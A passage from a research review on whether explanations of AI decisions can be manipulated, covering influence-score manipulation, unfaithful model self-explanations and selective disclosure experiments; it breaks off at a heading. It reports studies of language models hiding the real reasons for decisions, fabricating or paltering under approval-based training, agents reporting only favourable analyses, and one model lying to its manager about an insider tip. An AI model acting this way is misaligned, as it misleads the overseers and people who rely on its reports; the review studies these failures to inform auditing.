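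The training loss gives a second clue. Koh and Liang's formula assumes that the model has the lowest possible training loss. With only these two applicants, the loss keeps falling as θ grows, so it has no lowest point. Developers normally prevent this by adding a penalty for large parameters, called regularisation. If the penalty is λθ²/2, each value of λ has exactly one best θ, so at most one of our two models can be the correct result of the bank's stated training procedure. An auditor with the training file can check either model by calculating the slope of the total loss, which should be zero at the best θ.

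But this check fails if the bank can choose the penalty after seeing the rankings. A λ of about 0.92 makes θ = 0.5 the best value, and a λ of about 0.03 makes θ = 2 the best. A bank that tries both and then states the penalty it prefers will pass. This is the same kind of cherry-picking as choosing a distance measure after seeing the counterfactuals. The auditor needs evidence of when and why the bank chose its penalty.

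The check is also weaker for neural networks. Their training loss usually has many low points, so several models with different rankings could each be at one of them.

### Moving a chosen example to the top

In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) tested how often a developer could raise a chosen training example to first place in the influence ranking. They imagined a company that pays for training data according to its influence and has secretly agreed to favour one supplier. The company can't change the data and calculates the scores honestly, but it controls the model's training.

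The researchers used linear classifiers, which are closely related to the one-parameter model above. A ready-made neural network turned each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the classifier learned to label pictures from those numbers. For each dataset, the researchers picked 50 training images at random and tried to raise each one to the top of the ranking.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the honest model | Reached first place with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Best result with no limit on lost accuracy |
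|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% (5.7 points lost) |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% (5.4 points lost) |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% (3.8 points lost) |

An auditor would see a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right perhaps 87% of the time instead of 90%. Without the unmanipulated model for comparison, the auditor would have no reason to find that suspicious.

The most obvious method, giving the chosen image much more weight during training, never made it rank first. The formula suggests this is because the model fits a heavily weighted image better, which shrinks the image's gradient and tends to lower its score.

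Images that already ranked near the very top or bottom were the easiest to raise, because their scores were most sensitive to changes in the parameters. Yadav and colleagues also did better when they had many acceptable images to choose from. A bank that would accept any one of a hundred ordinary loans at the top of its list therefore has an easier task than a company that must raise one particular image.

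When the researchers recalculated the scores with test images they had not used to alter the model, the chosen example tended to fall in the ranking, though it could still be among the top few hundred. Auditors can therefore make this kind of steering harder, but not impossible, by supplying new test cases.

These scores measure influence on the total loss across a whole test set. An explanation of one refusal would use the scores for a single case, where the success rates may be different.

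### Effects on fairness

In a second experiment, Yadav and colleagues studied a method that uses influence scores to make models fairer. The method trains a first model, calculates the influence of every training example, and uses the scores to weight the examples. It then trains a second model on the reweighted data.

The researchers altered only the first model's confidence, as in the example with two applicants, so all its classifications stayed the same. They used three standard datasets: one on income, with men and women as the two groups; one on credit risk, with groups defined by age; and one on whether defendants were arrested again, with groups defined by race. They measured fairness by the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

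The alteration widened that gap by up to 16 percentage points in the second model and left the model's accuracy about the same. An auditor who tested the second model would find the unfairness, but the first model's decisions would not explain it.

### Examples that cannot reach the top

Yadav and colleagues also proved that some training examples can never reach the top of the influence ranking, whatever the model's parameters. Their proof uses a single test case and a training set that contains an exact copy of that case and a mirror image of it, with every feature reversed but the same label.

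In a linear model, any change that makes the copy more likely to get the right label makes the mirror image less likely to get it. Giving the copy more weight therefore always lowers the loss on the test case, while giving the mirror image more weight always raises it. Under the paper's sign convention, the copy always has a negative score and the mirror image a positive one. The copy therefore can't rank above the mirror image, and if the file contains ten mirror images, the copy can't reach the top ten.

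(Read literally, this convention puts the most harmful examples first, which is an odd basis for paying suppliers. If we reverse the sign, the same argument shows that the mirror image can never overtake the copy.)

The theorem shows only that such datasets exist, so an auditor can't use it to work out whether a particular bank's data contain examples like this, or how many. The experiments are a better guide to how often steering fails. Even with no limit on lost accuracy, 6% to 15% of the chosen images never reached first place.

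A developer could instead simply invent the scores, but Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who can submit test cases can detect this. To guard against altered models, they suggest checking that the model is at a minimum of its training loss or requiring cryptographic proof of honest training.

They left large models to future research. The 2026 version, *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri), also uses logistic regression, the type of model in the example above.

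### *Star Wars* and Shakespeare

In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) have since tested a small language model. Several companies and music-rights organisations want AI developers to pay authors according to how much their work influences each output. A developer in such a scheme would save money if the scores pointed to books that are free to use.

The researchers trained a model with about 11 million parameters on 20 popular books. They treated five of the books as free and the other 15 as works whose authors were owed money, and repeated the experiment with five different ways of dividing the books. An independent party calculated the scores, using the true training data and the model that wrote the text. The developer didn't know which scoring method that party would use.

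The developer could only continue training the model. In the strongest version, this improved the model's fit to the paid books relative to the free ones, but the paid authors earned less. Examples that a model has learned well have small gradients, so the scores moved towards the books it had learned badly.

Before the extra training, the paid authors received about 72 cents of every dollar. Afterwards, they received about 26 cents under TRAK, a fast method of estimating influence in large networks, and about 60 cents under another method, LoGra. Keating and colleagues report these as falls of 62.5% and 16.7%. In a separate demonstration, they trained a model on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. George Lucas's share for a passage the model wrote about Luke and the Death Star fell from 45 cents to 10 cents under TRAK.

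The altered model still sounded like the paid authors. Another AI model, asked which of the 20 books each passage resembled, picked the right one 82% of the time, up from 67%. But the altered model's accuracy at predicting the next character in unseen passages from the paid books fell from 68.1% to 48.4%. A milder version cut the authors' share under TRAK by 35.8%, with accuracy at 58.0%.

An auditor with an earlier copy of the model would notice losses of that size. Another clue is that the two scoring methods agreed almost exactly before the extra training but differed by 34 cents afterwards. Scoring methods often disagree even when nobody has manipulated the scores, so a gap alone isn't proof, but a gap that appears suddenly between two versions of a model should be explained.

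The experiment concerns payments, but a developer might have the same motive in an audit. If a regulator suspects that a model learned from private medical records, the developer would prefer influence scores that point to public textbooks. It is unknown whether this manipulation would work on a commercial model, because the model in the experiment is far smaller. Keating and colleagues plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

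### When the data supplier does it

The people who supply the data can inflate their own scores too. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, found that suppliers who made barely visible changes to their data could raise their share of the payments to between 185% and 643% of its original level. (The paper's abstract describes the same figures as increases.)

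*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) studies a related score, which measures how much more often a model gets an example right if it trained on that example. The paper found that data sellers could raise this score by changing only the data they sold, without knowing exactly how the buyer calculated it.

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied ten participants who train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each participant is scored on how much it improves the model, using a different method from Koh and Liang's formula. The participant with the lowest score moved from last place to between second and seventh, while the shared model's accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of its original level.

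To detect any of this, an auditor would have to examine where the most influential examples came from. Checking the developer's model would not reveal it, because the developer in these studies is honest.

### How accurate are honest scores?

Koh and Liang acknowledged that the theory behind their formula doesn't hold for models whose training loss isn't bowl-shaped, which includes most neural networks. They reported that the estimates could still be useful for such models.

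Later researchers found serious problems with influence scores. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that a small change to the test input alters the test gradient and therefore the influence scores. The effect grows with the number of input features. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended strongly on the regularisation penalty and the choice of test case. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues thought the cause of this fragility was still unclear and re-examined the experiments and the usual ways of checking the scores.

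The formula can be inaccurate even for our bank with two applicants. If we start with the model at θ = 2, delete the applicant at x = 1 and retrain with the same penalty, θ falls to 1.21. The formula predicts 1.37, so it misses about a fifth of the change. It calculates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight and scales it up proportionally to estimate the effect of full deletion.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction to the usual formula, which ignores the change in the Hessian when an example is deleted. For logistic regression, the correction divides each example's estimate by 1 − h, where h is the share of the curvature that the example itself contributes. The correction is about 1% when h is 0.01 and doubles the estimate when h is 0.5.

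They tested it on pictures, emails and sound recordings by deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, refitting the model and comparing the real effect with the prediction. The rescaled scores came close to the real effect in nearly every case, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The ordinary scores did worst when the model had about as many parameters as training examples, or more, and when the penalty was weak. All the models were logistic regressions on fixed embeddings, so the results don't cover training a whole neural network.

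The correction can also overshoot. For our bank, it predicts that θ will fall to 0.61 instead of 1.21, because deleting half the training file is too large a change for it to estimate accurately.

In another experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the training data. The ordinary scores tended to underestimate how much that copy had changed the model's output for the image, and the rescaled scores were much closer. An auditor looking for a planted example should therefore prefer the rescaled scores. But because h differs between examples, rescaling can change the ranking, which lets a developer choose between two defensible lists unless the type of score is specified in advance in the selection rule.

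### Scores with a guaranteed range

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) calculates a range within which an influence score must stay if the training data change by a limited amount. If the ranges for two examples don't overlap, no such change can reverse their order.

They applied this to TRAK scores for an image classifier. With the standard measure of changes in the data, the ranges were too wide to guarantee the order of any pair. With a measure adapted to the model's features, they could guarantee the order of 68.7% of the pairs they compared.

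That is an advance, but the two percentages use different definitions of a "limited" change, which accounts for part of the improvement. The researchers also trained only the network's last layer, which has 5,130 parameters. The guarantee covers only changes in the training data. It would not help an auditor if the developer had altered the model, because the ranges would surround the altered scores.

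Part of the calculation may still help auditors find mislabelled data. The ranges are widest for unusual training examples, which are often mislabelled. When Li and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, 94.1% of those images were among the fifth of the data that their method marked as most unusual. An auditor with limited time could check that fifth first.

### Which method, and which stage of training?

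Developers of language models can choose among many ways to score training data. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 of them on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some compare gradients, as Koh and Liang's formula does. Others compare the model's internal states, use embeddings from a separate model, or count shared words.

Methods from different families produced very different rankings, with almost no correlation between gradient and embedding methods. Even adding the Hessian to a simple gradient method greatly changed the overall ranking. These patterns were much the same for all seven models.

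The methods agreed better on a simpler question, which of two documents ranks higher. Schoenegger and Roth tried to predict one method's answer from another method's scores. When both methods belonged to the same family, the predictions were often right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across families, only combinations of word-counting and embedding methods exceeded 65%. The researchers fitted the relationship separately for each test case, so even two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would score well, and a high figure doesn't mean that two lists look alike.

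Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. This takes much less effort than altering a model and leaves no trace in it. A developer could calculate influence in 12 ways, publish the most flattering list and describe the method accurately. Schoenegger and Roth don't identify a best method that an auditor could insist on, because they measured agreement rather than accuracy.

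Influence scores also depend on the stage of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and change sign during training. They predicted these shifts from theory and confirmed them in a small model. Developers often save copies of a model as training proceeds, and an example that supports an answer in one copy may count against it in the next, so the bank should also state in its selection rule which copy it used.

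Researchers still lack a dependable method for finding which training data most influenced a language model's output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "a fundamental open problem". Its method is to briefly train the model towards and away from a text it has written, then measure which training examples the model fits better or worse. This method did better than earlier ones on measures of influence.

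In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, checking the influence scores by retraining took about 5,700 hours of GPU time, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

A credit model is usually much smaller. An auditor who has the bank's training file and original settings can retrain a logistic regression with 20 features in seconds. If the result differs from the bank's model, the bank needs to explain why. If it matches, the auditor can delete the applications at the top of the bank's list, retrain, and see how much the woman's result changes, without relying on an influence score.

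## Can a model pick flattering examples when it explains itself?

There is strong evidence that language models often explain a decision with examples that don't match how they actually decide. There is also good evidence that they leave out facts that changed their answer, but less evidence that they leave out the embarrassing ones in particular. There seems to be no direct evidence yet that a model chooses examples to mislead a reviewer.

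### Where the examples come from

A bank that uses a large language model can ask the model why it refused the 30-year-old woman, instead of using a separate program to find examples. The model might answer that it refused two similar applicants last month, or that it would have approved her if her income had been €3,000 higher.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. It generates the refusal this way, then generates the explanation from text that now includes the refusal. Unless the developer adds tools for it, the model doesn't search the bank's files or rerun the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are therefore unlikely to reflect real introspection. The "similar applicant" the model cites could be a real case from the training data, a blend of several, or made up.

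A model may also supply a precedent when no suitable one is available. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave models lists of legal holdings that did not include the one the court had relied on. Most of the language models still picked a holding, and some did so in more than four out of five cases.

### Counterfactuals that don't work

An auditor can test these counterfactuals by submitting the changed case in a new conversation, so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven language models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three small datasets, each containing every combination of a few features. One had 1,600 houses, described by floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the models had to judge whether each was worth more than $1.5 million. Because the researchers had each model's answer for every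 house, they knew the smallest change that would have reversed any answer.

When asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually gave one that worked, but it was often far larger than necessary. Asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. The answer is true, but the owner of an ordinary house would learn almost nothing from it about how the model values their home.

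When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On an income dataset, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9% of the answers were the smallest change that worked. Under this rule, a counterfactual that works but changes more than necessary would count as cherry-picked, even without a motive to mislead.

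These failures look more like poor self-prediction than strategy. The models could measure distance well enough, since o3 found the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. But in the 30 reasoning traces the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

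Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models of different sizes from two older families. With each doubling in size, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points.

They also found that prompting the model to name the main reasons for its answer and then change those parts of the text made its explanations look better while making them less accurate. The changes became smaller and matched more of the words people had marked as important, but fewer of them reversed the answer. An auditor should therefore treat the prompt as part of the selection rule.

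### Real cases shown before the decision

A developer can avoid invented examples by having the system retrieve real documents. Those documents can have influenced the answer only if the model saw them before answering, and even then they may not have.

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that see past cases before deciding. In one example, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The researchers showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three similar requests, either weaker ones that should be refused under the rules or stronger ones that should be approved. They also varied the outcome recorded for each request.

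| Past requests shown | Refunds approved in six attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Weaker, marked as refused | 0 |
| Weaker, marked as approved | 6 |
| Weaker, no outcome shown | 6 |
| Stronger, no outcome shown | 0 |

Next to guests who had no water at all, ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience.

Across 65 borderline requests, changing the recorded outcomes from refused to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models also approved more often after this change, but the largest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no clear shift in that direction. When no outcomes were shown, the approval rates of all six fell by 13 to 41 points after they saw the stronger requests.

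These cases did influence the decisions, but a reader could easily misunderstand how. Someone who sees three approved requests next to an approval will assume that the model followed precedent, but it may have approved the new request because the other three looked weaker. An auditor can check by rerunning the decision with different cases, or with the same cases but different outcomes.

### Citations and matching text

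Many systems retrieve several passages, write an answer and cite a passage for each sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the sentence, from a faithful one, which the answer depended on. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" and then cite any passage that supports it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different source. A small model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still available. The citation switched in this way for 9% to 15% of the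 cited sentences in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that developers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, were no less prone to switching overall. The test shows that superficial wording can determine which source a model cites, but it can't show which passage, if any, the original answer came from.

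Other systems look for related text only after the model has finished its answer. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It searches 3.2 billion training documents for word sequences that also appear in the answer and keeps the most distinctive ones, about 23 for an answer of typical length. It then fetches up to ten documents for each sequence, choosing at random if more than ten match, and ranks them by how many words they share with the conversation.

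A match of this kind shows only that the answer resembles the document, because the model might have written the same sentence without ever seeing it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that it is true. A missing match doesn't rule out influence either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that in longer pieces of code, renaming the variables breaks up the matching sequences, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. To test for influence, an auditor would have to retrain the model without the document or rely on an influence score.

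### Facts that the explanation leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models could base an answer on a social stereotype and then give a different reason for it. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues developed a more general test. They had a second model remove or swap one fact in a question, measured how much the answers changed, and counted how often the explanations mentioned that fact.

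In an example inspired by Turpin's work, researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

Explanations can also omit influences other than prejudice. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answers about 20 times as much as what they were doing, yet its explanations always mentioned what they were doing and never their wealth. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose when the question included their wealth, but often picked the man who was asking for help when it didn't. Its explanations probably left out the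 effect of safety training.

In one medical question, a patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect on the answers. A patient's mental state is not an embarrassing reason for a treatment decision, so its omission suggests that models leave out important facts of every kind, some of which happen to be unfavourable. The study covered only 30 questions for each of its two main tasks, and all three models it tested are now old.

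*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with newer models. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged cases such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted how each one would judge a similar case, with and without reading its explanation. Reading the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Raising accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, would remove a quarter of the errors.

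A model's own explanation was also slightly more useful than one from a different model that gave the same answer. This is some evidence that models have some information about how they decide.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the similar case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

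Apparent hidden preferences like that one weren't the usual pattern. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were no more common if the similar case differed in sex, race or age, but they were more common if it differed in education or occupation. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and weren't trying to conceal bias. But the models had no clear reason to hide anything in these tests, so the results may not apply to a model that has one.

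### How training can favour convincing explanations

Explanations can become selective without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, which makes the models more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. A rater usually can't see which facts or cases the model left out, so a one-sided explanation can score as well as a balanced one, or better.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a small shopping assistant before and after training for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. Those claims were unfounded rather than selective, but the study also found more "paltering" after the training. Paltering is making true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's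 past returns without mentioning its high risks. The paltering result is less certain because people often disagreed about which statements were misleading in the ways the study measured.

Rewarding a model for correct answers instead of approval makes it less misleading, but may not improve its explanations. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained a model to answer questions using a reward for true correctness. It misled people less than a model trained with an imperfect reward, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

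Training a model purely to persuade has a stronger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) cast small models as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for convincing a simulated juror. Each model had a fixed list of evidence. Against a sceptical juror, the models went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. They often failed to recognise their own inventions as false, so at least some weren't deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues also found that the models distorted the real evidence more, but didn't measure how often they left out evidence for the defence, which would be closer to cherry-picking.

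### Do models choose examples in order to mislead?

None of these experiments tested which examples a model picks from a file of real past cases when it has to defend a decision to a reviewer. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that analyse data, which can try many defensible analyses and report only one.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told AI agents to analyse data rigorously, but gave each one a prior belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent ran 100 analyses and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs reported different results from the same data, even after the researchers had scrambled it to remove any real relationship. The analysis an agent chose supported its assigned belief more than the average of the 100 it had run. This is selective reporting, but the agents may simply have found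 the evidence for their assigned belief more convincing.

Asking for a good result is enough to produce the same effect. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four agents for one compelling, defensible finding in simulated data that contained no real effects. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single analysis fixed in advance. Some agents selected strongly for significant results while claiming not to. In a separate test on real data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant.

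Agents don't always respond this way. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to look for the defensible result that best supported a hypothesis. One became more likely to conclude that the hypothesis was right. The other reported significant supporting results 5.0% of the time, down from 15.8% before the instruction.

A model can also deliberately leave something out. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), a small model used an insider tip to make a simulated trade, planned in its private reasoning not to mention the tip, and told its manager it had relied only on public data. The model was hiding the real reason for its decision, which is different from choosing among true examples.

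## Do selected examples change what reviewers believe?

Selected examples change what people believe. In experiments, readers discount evidence picked by the other side, but usually not enough. In the most precise test, they mostly lowered their estimates by about two-thirds as much as they should have. Experiments with explanations of AI models suggest the same, although few used hand-picked examples. The participants were students and crowd workers, not professional auditors.

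### What silence should tell a reader

In theory, a careful reader can avoid being misled by a sender who withholds bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981, and the result is known as unravelling.

Suppose the bank has the files of the five past applicants most similar to the refused woman, and it wants the auditor to think that it routinely refuses people like her. It refused between one and five of them, and the auditor considers each number equally likely. The bank can show all five files or none, and it can't alter them.

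If banks never showed their files, the auditor would guess three refusals, the average. A bank with four or five refusals would then do better to show its files. The auditor knows this, and so would assume that a bank withholding its files has one, two or three refusals, and would guess two. A bank with three would then do better to show its files as well. That leaves banks with one or two, so a bank with two would also show its files. Only a bank with one refusal gains nothing by showing its files, so the auditor can infer that any bank withholding them has one.

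This works only if the auditor can verify the files and knows that the bank has them. Suppose instead that the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank never kept such files. A bank may then be silent because it has no files, so the auditor's best guess for a silent bank is about 2.6 refusals. A bank with one or two refusals can look better than it is by staying silent, because the auditor can't tell it from a bank with no files.

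An auditor who doesn't know what is in the example pool can't treat a missing case as bad news, because she doesn't know the case exists.

### Choosing from a large pool

A developer who explains a decision with examples shows a few cases and leaves out thousands. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) turned this situation into a game.

An urn is either red or yellow, with equal probability, and contains balls marked A, B, C or D. As make up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow urn. The sender sees the urn's colour, draws some balls and shows one of them to the receiver, who estimates the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more if that estimate is higher, so a selfish sender will show an A whenever they draw one.

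How much an A should count depends on how many balls the sender drew:

| Balls drawn | Chance of at least one A, yellow urn | Chance of at least one A, red urn | Probability of red after seeing an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 82% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.7% | 60% |
| 50 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 50% |

When the sender draws 50 balls, the A is useless as evidence, because the sender could have found one in either urn. The receiver sees the same true evidence in all three rows, so if she doesn't know how many balls the sender drew, she can't tell whether to answer 82% or 50%.

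Showing more balls helps, but it helps less when the sender has more balls to choose from. If the sender draws ten balls and shows three, three As are strong evidence of a red urn, because a sender with a red urn can show them 90% of the time and one with a yellow urn only 7% of the time. If the sender draws 50 balls, one with a yellow urn can show three As 89% of the time, so three As are little better evidence than one. A list of five refused neighbours may therefore be informative if the bank chose them from ten applicants, but not if it chose them from 10,000.

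### When selection helps the reader

A selected sample can even be better evidence than a random one of the same size. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) showed that selection always helps a decision-maker under some distributions of the random errors in the data and always harms one under others.

Suppose a developer runs a noisy fairness test ten times and reports only the best score. Each score is the model's true fairness plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of ten errors averages 1.54, with a standard deviation of only 0.59. An auditor who knows the score is the best of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than a single random run would give.

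A different error distribution can reverse this result. An exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, so extreme scores vary more. If single errors again have a standard deviation of 1, the largest of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24, and selection harms the auditor. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2018 version identifies the Gumbel distribution as the dividing line between the two cases. With Gumbel errors, selection shifts the best score upwards without changing its spread, so an auditor who knows the number of runs is no worse off.

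All of this assumes that the auditor knows how many runs there were. For the best of 50 runs with normal errors, she would need to subtract 2.25 instead of 1.54. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the number of runs tends to hurt the reader, although the selected sample can still be better than a random one. They also describe cases in which selection helps a reader who doesn't suspect it. If she is strongly inclined to reject every model, inflated scores may lead her to accept more good models than bad ones.

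This good news probably doesn't extend far to example-based explanations. Unlike a test score, which can always be a little higher, the outcome of a past application is either approval or refusal. A refusal, like an A in letter grades, is the strongest evidence available, and the bank can nearly always find enough refusals in a large pool. Farina and colleagues prove that when evidence comes in a limited number of grades and the sender shows only the best, the value of that evidence falls to zero as the pool grows.

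### Do readers allow for it?

People are too trusting even in the simpler case where someone just withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders decide whether to reveal private information to receivers. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the missing information, at least without repeated feedback. The senders had predicted the receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who withheld more had good reason to expect too little scepticism.

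*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a similar experiment in which the sender could reveal one or two attributes. Senders expected receivers to be especially suspicious if they revealed only one of two, but receivers were no more suspicious than before. A reader may likewise not wonder why a bank leaves out the sex of the neighbours it shows as examples.

Farina and colleagues tested selection directly, with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Each student stayed a sender or a receiver for all 30 rounds, with changing partners. The receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and they saw all the drawn balls after every round. The researchers analysed the last 15 rounds, when everyone had some experience.

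When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, receivers' average estimate was 64%. Given how senders actually behaved, the best answer was roughly 55%, according to the researchers' regression. This is higher than the 50% in the table because some senders with a yellow urn were reluctant to mislead and didn't show their best ball.

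When the sender chose from a larger pool, receivers lowered their estimates for messages of equal quality, but only by 64% to 66% of the ideal amount in three of the four comparisons and by 80% in the other. Receivers also gave too little credit for being shown more balls. With ten balls drawn and the same average quality shown, they should have estimated about 18 percentage points higher when the sender had to show three balls instead of one, but they went only about eight points higher.

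When senders had no more balls than they could show, they held back about a third of them. When they had 50 to choose from, they showed 97% to 100% of the permitted number, picking good ones. Requiring a bank to show exactly three examples would therefore change little, since it would willingly show three favorable ones.

An auditor may do worse than these students, because a developer doesn't usually reveal the whole pool after each explanation.

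### Misleading explanations of AI models

Experiments with balls in urns leave out much of what makes an explanation persuasive. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used a more realistic task. They built a model that uses race and gender to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified summaries of how it behaved.

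Among those who saw the actual rules, 9.1% trusted the model, compared with 10% of those who saw a summary that mentioned race and gender. Trust rose to 70% when the summary left out race and gender, and to 88% when it also mentioned relevant facts such as earlier failures to appear in court. All three summaries matched the model's predictions at least 97% of the time. Rules that never mention race or gender can still imitate the model because other features carry much of the same information.

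The differences are very large, but only about ten students saw each version. The study is good evidence that leaving out an incriminating fact can win over people with legal training. But its explanations were lists of rules, so it doesn't show that a few selected cases would have the same effect.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, come closer to addressing that question. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, which is high, but below the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

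The researchers recruited 83 people online and showed each of them eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the three most similar past candidates. Those three really were the most similar, but the display gave their actual exam results instead of the model's predictions for them. Most Black men in the data had passed, so the display hid that the model would have failed them all.

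The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model's fairness toward different races 3.9 on average, and the third group rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule completely.

This example-based explanation misled people with true facts because of which outcome it reported. But people saw the neighbours and the charts together, so the experiment can't show how much of the 13-point difference came from each.

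Explanations seem to mislead people less when they include the case against an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers among those people accepted from a language model. Explanations that argued only for the answer led people to accept many wrong ones, and the share was lowest when the explanation covered both merits and weaknesses. For prototypes, the natural counterpart would be to show the criticisms as well, although the study didn't test this.

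### Confidence in wrong predictions

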